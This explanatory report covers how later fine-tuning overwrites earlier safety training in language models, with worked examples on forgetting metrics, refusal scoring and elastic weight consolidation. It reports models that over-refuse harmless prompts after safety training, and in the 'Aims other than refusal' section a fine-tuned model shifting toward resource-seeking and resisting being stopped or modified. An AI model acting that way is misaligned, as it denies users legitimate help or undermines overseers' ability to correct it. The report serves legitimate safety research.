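# Measuring how later training overwrites earlier training in neural networks, and what the measures show about alignment

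## What happens to earlier training when a model is trained again?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the network's performance on a task, such as recognising digits or answering questions. If developers then train the same network on a second task without reusing data from the first, its performance on the first often drops. Psychologists using small networks to model memory encountered this problem in the late 1980s. It now matters in practice for large language models, because developers train them in many stages, and the stage that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is often not the last.

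### How a training step can undo old learning

Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs on a given set of examples get further from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss contains one slope per parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. A gradient step moves each parameter a little in the direction opposite to its slope. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

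Examples outside the loss L have no effect on the training step. If L covers only new data, the step is the same whether it leaves old behaviour unchanged or destroys it. A network with two parameters can show this.

A network with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old example has inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2, and earlier training has left both parameters at 1, so the output is correct. The new example has inputs (1, 0) and a target of 3, but the network outputs 1, an error of −2. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope for each parameter is the error times that parameter's input, which gives −2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. A step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises w₁ from 1 to 2 and leaves w₂ at 1. The loss on the new example falls from 2 to 0.5, while the loss on the old example, which is not computed during this training, rises from 0 to 0.5. Further steps move w₁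 toward 3, where the output on the new example is correct but the output on the old one is 4 instead of 2.

This damage was avoidable, because the setting w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 fits both examples. Training on both at once finds this setting. As soon as the output for the old example rises above 2, that example contributes slopes too, and these push w₂ down to compensate. Training on the new example alone never moves w₂, because the slope for w₂ is always zero on that example.

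In joint training, a model trains on all the objectives together. In sequential training, it trains on one objective and then on another, without the first one's data. Interference is the change in performance on the first objective caused by training on the second. It is harmful in this example, but training on a second objective can also improve performance on the first.

### Catastrophic forgetting

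Researchers expected new learning to disturb old learning somewhat in these networks, but they were surprised by how much it did. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five passes over the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later only 1% were correct, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of them right.

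People forget old material gradually as they learn new material. McCloskey and Cohen used a network to repeat an experiment in which people learned one list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cues but different answers. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered about half of the first, while the network retained almost none of it. The same network learned both lists without trouble when they were mixed together, so it had enough capacity for both. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in several networks trained on items one after another. Ratcliff tried several fixes, including giving a network prior learning, but none solved the problem.

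This effect became known as catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. French traces it to the same feature that makes these networks useful, which is that one set of weights serves all the examples. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from cases it has seen to cases it has not, but it also means that no weight belongs to one piece of knowledge alone. A trained network sits at a point in the space of all possible weight settings, and new training moves it to a different point based only on the new examples. Parts of that space have what French calls "weight cliffs", where even a short move ruins earlier learning.

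Early work gave one reason to hope that large pretrained models would avoid catastrophic forgetting. French reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a well-structured domain, later learning caused no catastrophic interference, presumably because the new examples resembled what the network had already learned. A language model has had more of this kind of preparation than any network of the 1990s. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives a second reason, which is that a network with far more parameters than it needs probably has a good solution to the new task close to its old one. But ordinary gradient steps don't steer the network toward a nearby solution that also preserves the old task. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on ten Atari games in turn with plain gradient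 descent, it was never able to play more than one of them at any given time, although other researchers had already trained single networks to play several such games jointly.

Joint training isn't always practical because it requires keeping the old data and continuing to train on it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks. The 2024 review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another.

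### The order in which a language model learns

Large language models are normally trained in sequential stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model trains on a huge and varied body of text and becomes a "base model", from post-training, which refines the base model for use. One recent, fully documented example is the family of models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026). The largest, with 375 billion parameters, first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The team then trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and used supervised fine-tuning to address the remaining gaps. Each stage started from the parameters that the previous stage produced.

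Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on prompts paired with the wanted answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the wanted answer, so lowering the loss makes that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The textbook chapter in *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is the only stage where the model learns from its own outputs instead of a fixed dataset.

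*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard recipe for learning from human preferences, in which supervised fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all possible outputs, of P(output) × log[P(output)/Q(output)]. If a model used to refuse a request with probability 0.9 and answer it with probability 0.1, and now does each half the time, the divergence of the old distribution from the new one is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two gives 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. The penalty limits how much the model's outputs change on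 the prompts used in that stage of training. If those prompts include no harmful requests, it does not directly limit changes in how the model responds to such requests.

Developers place safety training at different points in this order. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding safety data only in the later rounds of reinforcement learning, alongside training in instruction following and tool use. This is closer to joint training than a separate safety stage would be. Whatever the order, training can continue after release, when the developer may update the model and customers may adapt it to their own purposes.

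Alignment training can therefore be treated as the earlier objective and the new capability as the later one. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and in most experiments on this subject it means training the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) call safety alignment task 1 and a customer's data task 2. The aim is to fit task 2 while keeping the loss on the safety data about where it was, whereas ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the customer's data. This matches the two-parameter example, with refusals in place of the old target. The customer usually has no copy of the safety data, so joint training is possible only if the provider arranges it.

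The later objective can also be the developer's own, such as training a model to reason at length. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a broad loss of safety from this training, based on comparisons within the Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, and across the successive post-training stages of OLMo 3. The OLMo comparison is the more direct evidence, because switching a mode on and off in one set of weights doesn't compare a model before and after training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) starts from the same observation, that reasoning-oriented training can erode earlier safety training.

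Many fine-tuning experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, because it takes fewer computing resources than training all the weights. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The model's earlier behaviour can still change even though W does not, because the layer's output depends on the sum.

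### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of a model's answers to a fixed set of harmful requests that a judge rates unsafe. The judge is now mostly another language model. A lower rate means a safer model. Rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because they depend on the requests and the judge. For example, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) counts only prompts reworked to get past a model's defences, which are a harder test than plain requests.

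Qi, Zeng and colleagues linked forgetting to alignment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). In part of the study, they tested benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data with no harmful content. They trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

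On the 330 instructions, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly, a similar dataset, produced somewhat smaller rises, to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama. The Llama training used Meta's recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, but more passes over the data did not reliably do so.

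These models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success rates as high as 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples.

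Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, without deciding between them. In the second case, training a model to follow instructions more readily directly weakens its tendency to refuse. The two-parameter network shows why the difference matters. Its parameters had a setting that satisfied both examples, and joint training found it. If the new example had used the same inputs as the old one but a target of 3 instead of 2, no setting could have satisfied both, and joint training would have settled on a compromise.

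Qi and colleagues came close to joint training when they mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, still far above the original model's 5.5%. The remaining gap could reflect an irreducible tension between the old and new training. It could also arise because the added examples were a substitute for the original safety data, and the model learned from them by imitation alone, whereas its original alignment had also used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pham and colleagues, who mixed safety examples into Alpaca for a Llama 2 model, found a much steeper drop, from an attack success rate of about 51% with 50 random examples to about 7% with 1,000. They also found that too many such examples make a model refuse harmless questions.

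Most of the experiments that try to explain the effect use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and they mostly test refusal. Further training may affect honesty, or good conduct in long tasks with tools, differently from refusal, and measuring refusal rates would not detect the difference.

### Three kinds of measure

Researchers measure the overwriting of earlier training in three main ways. The first is to test the model's behaviour on the old task before and after the new training. In the small network, the loss on the old task rises from 0 to 2 over the whole of the new training. This test measures the behaviour people care about, but only on the inputs they test. In this report, "forgetting" means a drop in performance on the old task, even though the underlying knowledge may remain.

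A second approach is to estimate how much each parameter matters to the old task, usually with the Fisher information matrix. In the example, w₁ and w₂ matter equally, since raising either by 1 raises the old output by 1. But raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the old output unchanged, so the importance of each parameter alone doesn't determine how much changing them together affects the old task.

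The third measure compares the slopes of the two objectives. After the first step, the new example's slopes are (−1, 0) and the old example's are (1, 1). Their inner product, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, is −1. The negative sign means that a small further step that helps the new example will hurt the old one. Before the first step, the old example fits perfectly, so its slopes are all zero. The inner product is then zero too, even though the first step will hurt the old example.

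## How is forgetting scored from a model's behaviour?

Comparing a model's behaviour before and after new training is more complicated with several stages, because each stage can change the score on every earlier task. Researchers in continual learning, who study models that learn tasks one after another, record these scores in a standard table and summarise it with a few formulas.

### The performance matrix

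Suppose a model trains on T tasks, one after another. After each task, researchers test it on all T tasks, including those it hasn't trained on yet. The scores form a matrix R, where R(i,j) is the score on task j after training on the first i tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed this matrix and three summaries of it in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), because most earlier work reported only average performance across tasks.

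In this invented example, a model learns to refuse harmful requests, then trains on maths, then on code. The refusal score is the percentage of harmful requests it refuses.

| | Refusal | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| After refusal training | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| After maths training | 96 | 60 | 15 |
| After code training | 56 | 50 | 45 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, [R(T,1) + … + R(T,T)] / T. In this example, it is (56 + 50 + 45) / 3, or 50.3.

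Backward transfer (BWT) compares a model's final score on each task with its score just after learning that task. It is the average of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over the T − 1 tasks before the last. Refusal fell from 90 to 56 and maths from 60 to 50, so backward transfer is (−34 − 10) / 2 = −22. A negative value means that later training lowered scores on earlier tasks on average, and a positive value means that it raised them. Forward transfer is the average amount by which a model's score on each task, just before it trains on that task, exceeds the score of an untrained network.

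Models with similar average accuracy can forget very different amounts. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass over the data, a plain network averaged 0.53, with a backward transfer of −0.08. A network trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty that holds important weights near their old values, averaged 0.55, with a backward transfer of −0.19. A set of 20 small networks, one per task, averaged 0.56, with a backward transfer of zero. These separate networks could not forget because later tasks did not change their weights, but they also learned little compared with a single network trained on all the tasks shuffled together, which averaged 0.83.

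A year later, in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues named this second kind of failure intransigence, meaning an inability to learn the new task. They measured it as R*(k) − R(k,k), where R*(k) is the score on task k of a reference model trained on all the tasks' data at once. If joint training would have brought the code score to 55, the model in the example has an intransigence of 10 on code. Any method that protects old behaviour by restricting new learning needs this check, because a model can avoid forgetting simply by learning nothing new.

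Chaudhry and colleagues also proposed a different score, which measures forgetting from a task's best earlier result. The forgetting of task j is the highest R(i,j) from any stage before the last, minus R(T,j). Refusal peaked at 96 after the maths training and ended at 56, so its forgetting is 40. Forgetting for maths is 10, so the mean is 25. Backward transfer gives 22 because it starts from the 90 that refusal scored after its own training, which leaves out the 6 points later gained and then lost.

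Measuring forgetting from the peak score tends to overstate it when scores are noisy. Suppose a model's true refusal rate never changed, and each test had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The higher of two earlier scores would still exceed the last score by about 2.8 points on average, which would count as forgetting, while backward transfer would average zero.

### Losses that averages hide

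Refusal fell by 34 points between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence, but neither −22 nor 25 shows this. Two tasks that each lost 22 points would give the same backward transfer. The problem gets worse with more tasks. If refusal were one of ten tasks and the other earlier tasks held steady, its 34-point fall would give a backward transfer of −3.8. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, still lists average performance, forgetting, and forward and backward transfer as the field's main metrics, but warns that a high average can mask uneven results across tasks.

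A task's score is an average over test questions, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the answers one by one. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it, and backward transfer as the share that went from incorrect to correct. Say a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before training. After training, it gets 100 of those 800 wrong, but it correctly answers 100 that it had previously got wrong. Its accuracy is still 80%, while forgetting and backward transfer are each 10%.

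Lucky guesses account for some of these changes. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model guesses evenly among the k options when it doesn't know the answer. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a) / (k − 1), here 0.2 / 3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 20% error rate after training gives the share of questions expected to go from right to wrong by chance, which is 1.3%. The remaining 8.7% counts as forgetting. When they used this method in almost 30 comparisons of models before and after training, losses and gains often occurred together. Instruction tuning, for example, produced the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, but also substantial gains in maths.

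The correction for guessing doesn't apply to refusal tests, since they aren't multiple-choice, but the one-by-one count does. If a model starts answering 20 harmful requests it used to refuse and starts refusing 20 it used to answer, its attack success rate (ASR) stays the same.

### Putting alignment in the matrix

Forgetting scores cover only the tasks that researchers include. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models in turn on general instructions, maths problems, medical questions and reading comprehension. They computed backward transfer from the last three tasks only. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored +0.2 points, which suggests no forgetting. But its attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the four stages, was 44.2%, compared with 3.2% before any fine-tuning. Qwen3 4B had a backward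 transfer of −18.5 and an average ASR of 16.6%. Of the three models, Llama kept its task skills best and had the highest average ASR.

*TRACE* (2023), a benchmark for continual learning in language models, reports safety separately. Its "Safety Delta" is how much a model's scores on a group of safety datasets have changed since before the first new task. Many alignment experiments, such as those by Alssum and colleagues, use only two tasks, with alignment as task 1 and one fine-tuning dataset as task 2. Backward transfer is then R(2,1) − R(1,1), and the forgetting measure is the same number with the opposite sign. There is no averaging across tasks, so the result depends on how well the refusal score measures alignment.

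### Reading a refusal score

A rise in refusals is not always an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark but be useless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) leaves a control experiment unresolved because a model that could no longer respond selectively would have passed all of the paper's safety measures.

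Less extreme cases are common. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes safety training after which two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but also rejected over 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. Tests such as XSTest measure this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses both kinds of error together, and forgetting scores should also account for both. In the worked example, refusal of harmful requests rose from 90% to 96% after maths training. If refusal of harmless requests also rose from 5% to 25%, the gap between the two rates shrank from 85 points to 71, and the model got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

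Fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to answer sensibly at all. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, which are answered with a single letter. The model then tended to answer harmful questions with a single letter too, and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, rated many of these letters unsafe. The measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% for the original model to 48.7% for the fine-tuned version that did best at science. Much of that rise probably occurred because the model had lost the ability to write an answer. Cao and colleagues avoided this confusion by having their judges label incoherent text separately from compliance.

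A refusal score can also stay at its maximum while a model's tendency to refuse weakens. Suppose the probability that a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.6 during training. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the likeliest next token, it still refuses every time and the score doesn't move. Cao and colleagues found that behaviour partly lagged behind internal changes during fine-tuning. On each original model, they fitted a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal state just before it answers, then applied the classifier unchanged as training went on. In runs that ended with weaker refusal, the median separation had dropped to 0.50 of its original size after 25 of 200 steps, close to its final 0.45. Compliance with harmful requests had by then risen only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

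The delay can be much longer in a model that reasons before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and a change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same models gave steadily worse results as the harmful share grew. The training was deliberately harmful, so the size of the effect may not carry over to benign fine-tuning. A before-and-after comparison needs the same reasoning setting both times, and a test with reasoning on may miss damage that appears when a user turns it off.

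### Prompts, judges and chance

The choice of test questions can reverse a result. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, its harmfulness rate was well below the original model's on one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, but above it on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

The choice of judge also affects the score, partly because judges measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the harmfulness of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell between the first and fifth passes over the Alpaca data, while its compliance rose overall. A model can comply without doing much harm. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asks for insults to use on a relative, and a fine-tuned Llama model produces a mild remark about the economy. The judge counted this as fulfilling the request, although a separate toxicity score was only 0.04 out of 1.

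Judges agree more when the question is simple. In 98.7% of cases, Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on whether an answer complied. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used three labels (refuse, partial and comply) and found 89.1% agreement between two judges. Most of the answers were refusals, so these judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for Larsen's judges and 0.96 for Cao and colleagues'. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were unreliable judges of subtler harms, such as bad financial advice.

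Repeating the same fine-tuning gives different scores even when the prompts and judge are fixed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on Alpaca. They ran each combination five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Cao and colleagues, using larger models, found that scores from three seeds for the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds crossed their 10-point threshold for weakened refusal and others did not. One run per method is therefore not enough to show whether one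 defence beats another by 5 points.

The score can also depend on how long the model has been trained when it is tested. In Fraser and colleagues' open models, harmfulness rose or stayed high with further passes over the data. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and their colleagues generally saw it rise in the first two passes and then fall. In both of their 8-billion-parameter models it ended near its starting level, so a single test at the end would have missed the temporary rise.

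The label given to a model's response to the same prompt can change even without further training. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, which should give the same answer every time, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at least once in five repeats, because of small numerical differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Counting lost refusals prompt by prompt would therefore include some changes that training didn't cause.

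Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two independent sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference shows how much apparent forgetting comes from noise. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model's own variation, so adding questions improved precision more than finding a better judge would. The added questions have to be new, because answers to six paraphrases of one question tend to vary together and don't count as six independent tests.

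### Aims other than refusal

In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven aspects of alignment and found that fine-tuning did not change the overall score. Two of the seven did shift clearly: whether the model declines chances to expand its own resources, and whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Because Kaplan picked these two after seeing the results, the main experiment used new questions. Fine-tuning on harmful advice again clearly shifted the model toward self-interested behaviour.

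Truthfulness can also change separately from refusal. Bach and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids repeating common human falsehoods. This is related to honesty but distinct from it, since a model can repeat a falsehood without intending to deceive. On Qwen2.5 7B, EWC cut the average ASR from 36.7% to 17.4%, while the TruthfulQA score stayed at about 38. Another method, which confines each new task to separate directions in the weights, gave a similar ASR of 16.5% but a TruthfulQA score of 42.9, a difference that measuring refusals alone would have missed.

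## How does Fisher information show which parameters matter?

Fisher information gives an estimate of forgetting before the new training happens, while behavioural tests can measure it only afterwards. Researchers compute how strongly the old model's output probabilities on a set of inputs would respond to a small change in each parameter. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) then holds the parameters with high Fisher information more firmly in place during later training.

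### The Fisher matrix

A model with parameters θ gives each possible output y for an input x a probability, p(y|x). For one input and one output, let g be the gradient of log p(y|x), with one slope per parameter. The product ggᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is g(i) × g(j). The Fisher information matrix F is the average of these tables over the inputs and, for each input, over outputs drawn from the model's own distribution, not the correct answers in the training data.

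Each diagonal entry of F is the average squared slope for one parameter, so it is never negative. If an off-diagonal entry is positive, raising either of its two parameters tends to change the outputs in the same way, so the effects of raising one and lowering the other partly cancel out.

Fisher information depends on the inputs used to compute it. A Fisher matrix computed on everyday questions measures how much small changes to the parameters would affect the model's answers to those questions. To find the parameters that matter for refusal, researchers have to include harmful requests.

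Suppose a logistic model with one parameter, θ, refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) and otherwise answers. The slope of the log-probability with respect to θ is x(1 − p) for a refusal and −xp for an answer. The Fisher information is the average squared slope, F = p × x²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × x²p² = x²p(1 − p). With x = 1, F is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time and only 0.0099 when it refuses 99% of the time.

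### The quadratic rule

The Fisher matrix is useful because it approximates the KL divergence between a model's outputs before and after a small change to its parameters. Let d be the list of changes, one per parameter. On a given input, the divergence is the average of log p_old(y|x) − log p_new(y|x) over outputs drawn from the old model. For small d, the new log-probability is about

log p_old + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd,

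where H contains the second derivatives of the log-probability. Here gᵀd is the sum of each slope times its parameter's change, and dᵀHd is the sum of H(i,j) × d(i) × d(j) over all pairs of parameters. The divergence is therefore about minus the average of gᵀd, minus half the average of dᵀHd.

The average of gᵀd is zero. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so weighting each output by its probability leaves the plain sum of the slopes of the probabilities. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The second derivatives work similarly. H equals the second derivatives of p divided by p, minus ggᵀ. The part divided by p averages to zero for the same reason as before, so the average of H is −F, and the result is

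KL ≈ ½dᵀFd.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the same approximation. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) expresses the same idea by describing the Fisher matrix as the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the KL divergence.

Suppose F has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first parameter by 0.1 produces a divergence of about ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same change to the second parameter produces 0.005. The second parameter would have to move ten times as far to change the outputs as much.

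The rule describes changes in the outputs, whereas forgetting usually means a rise in the old loss. The Hessian of that loss uses the correct answers from the data, while F uses outputs drawn from the model. The two are equal if the model's predicted distribution matches the real distribution of labels (Benzing, 2020, *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*). In the logistic model they are equal whatever the labels, because the second derivative of the loss is x²p(1 − p) for either label. For deep networks, F usually only approximates the Hessian. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) notes that in some important cases F equals the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian that never gives negative curvature. When F is close to the Hessian and the old training has reached a minimum, where the loss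 has no slope, ½dᵀFd also estimates how much the old loss will rise.

The approximation can fail badly for large changes when the model starts out confident. In the logistic model with x = 1, refusing 99% of the time corresponds to θ ≈ 4.6. If later training lowers θ to 0, the model refuses only half the time. The approximation gives a divergence of ½ × 0.0099 × 4.6², or about 0.10, but the true value is 0.64. F starts low because a small change in θ barely alters a probability near 1, then rises to 0.25 as θ approaches 0. A low Fisher value shows that a behaviour would survive a small change to that parameter, but later training may change the parameter by a large amount.

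### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived EWC from Bayes' rule, which treats the parameters as unknown and asks how plausible each setting is given the data. If the data for an old task A and a new task B are independent once the parameters are fixed, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − a constant.

The term log p(B | θ) is minus the loss on task B. Task A contributes only through log p(θ | A), which measures how plausible each parameter setting is given A's data. With an exact version of this term, training on B alone would find the same parameters as training on both tasks together.

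Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation. This replaces the distribution with a normal distribution centred on θ*, the parameters at the end of task A. The slope at the peak is zero, so near the peak log p(θ | A) falls away as −½(θ − θ*)ᵀP(θ − θ*), where P measures how sharply it curves. If the prior contributes little, P is roughly the Fisher matrix times the number of examples in A. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries, F(i), and trains the network to minimise

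L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × the sum over all parameters of F(i) × (θ(i) − θ*(i))².

The constant λ absorbs the number of examples, and researchers choose it by trying several values. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring tying each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important parameters. A third task adds a second penalty of the same form.

With one parameter, the solution is simple. Let the new loss be ½(θ − θ_B)², which is lowest at θ_B. The slope of the total is (θ − θ_B) + λF(θ − θ*), and it is zero at

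θ = (θ_B + λFθ*) / (1 + λF).

This is a weighted average of the old and new values. If λF is 1, the parameter ends up halfway between them. If λF is 9, it moves only a tenth of the way to the new value.

The refusal example shows that a small F gives a parameter little protection. In that example, θ* is 4.6 and F is 0.0099. If θ = 0 is best for the new task and λ is 1, training ends at θ = 0.045, where the model refuses only 51% of the time. Raising λ to 100 keeps θ at about 2.3 and the refusal rate at 91%. But λ applies to every parameter, so one with an F of 0.25 could then move only about 4% of the way to its new best value. A λ large enough to protect confident behaviour may therefore prevent the network from learning much from the new task.

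### How well it worked

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks built from images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image in its own fixed way, so the tasks are equally hard but need different solutions. With plain training, the network quickly forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that held every parameter equally firmly reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned new tasks well and retained the old ones. Previous methods had managed at most two such tasks, while EWC handled a long sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

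The equal-penalty test separates the benefit of the Fisher weights from the benefit of staying near the old parameters. Later results conflict. Benzing cites an experiment by other researchers in which the equal penalty beat EWC, but could not reproduce it. In Benzing's runs on ten permuted MNIST tasks, the equal penalty reached 88% and EWC about 97%. Benzing attributes such conflicts to details such as the learning rate, the initial weights and the length of training. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) also found that Fisher weights worked significantly better than equal ones.

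Kirkpatrick and colleagues also ran a harder test on ten Atari games, scoring each from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play or better, for a maximum total of 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned several games but scored lower than ten separately trained networks. Besides the EWC penalty, it was helped by returning to each game several times, having a few parameters reserved for each game, and using a separate system to recognise which game it was playing. Its score improved only modestly when it was told the game instead.

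To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher values. They trained a network on a single game, added random noise to its weights and measured the drop in score. The score dropped less when they put more noise on the parameters with low Fisher values than when they spread the noise evenly, so the diagonal Fisher values did contain information about importance. They then added noise only in directions that, according to the Fisher matrix, should have no effect on the output. This noise hurt performance as much as the noise weighted toward low-Fisher parameters. They concluded that their method classed parameters as unimportant with too much certainty.

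### Estimating the Fisher values

The original paper didn't explain exactly how to compute the Fisher values, and it had no official code. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several versions that were in use.

The exact version of Fisher information follows the definition by computing a gradient for every possible output of each input, then weighting the squared gradients by the outputs' probabilities. The sampled version draws one output at random from the model's distribution, which gives the right answer on average but adds noise. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct label in the data. The batched version also uses the correct labels, but combines the gradients of many examples before squaring them. Van de Ven thinks this version is probably the most common in continual learning, because the popular libraries Avalanche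 and PyCIL use it.

Averaging the examples' slopes before squaring gives a different result from squaring each slope first. If two examples have slopes of 1 and −1, the average of their squared slopes is 1, but the square of their average slope is 0. Benzing shows that when random variation between examples dominates, squaring the average gradient of a batch of b examples gives about 1/b of the empirical Fisher.

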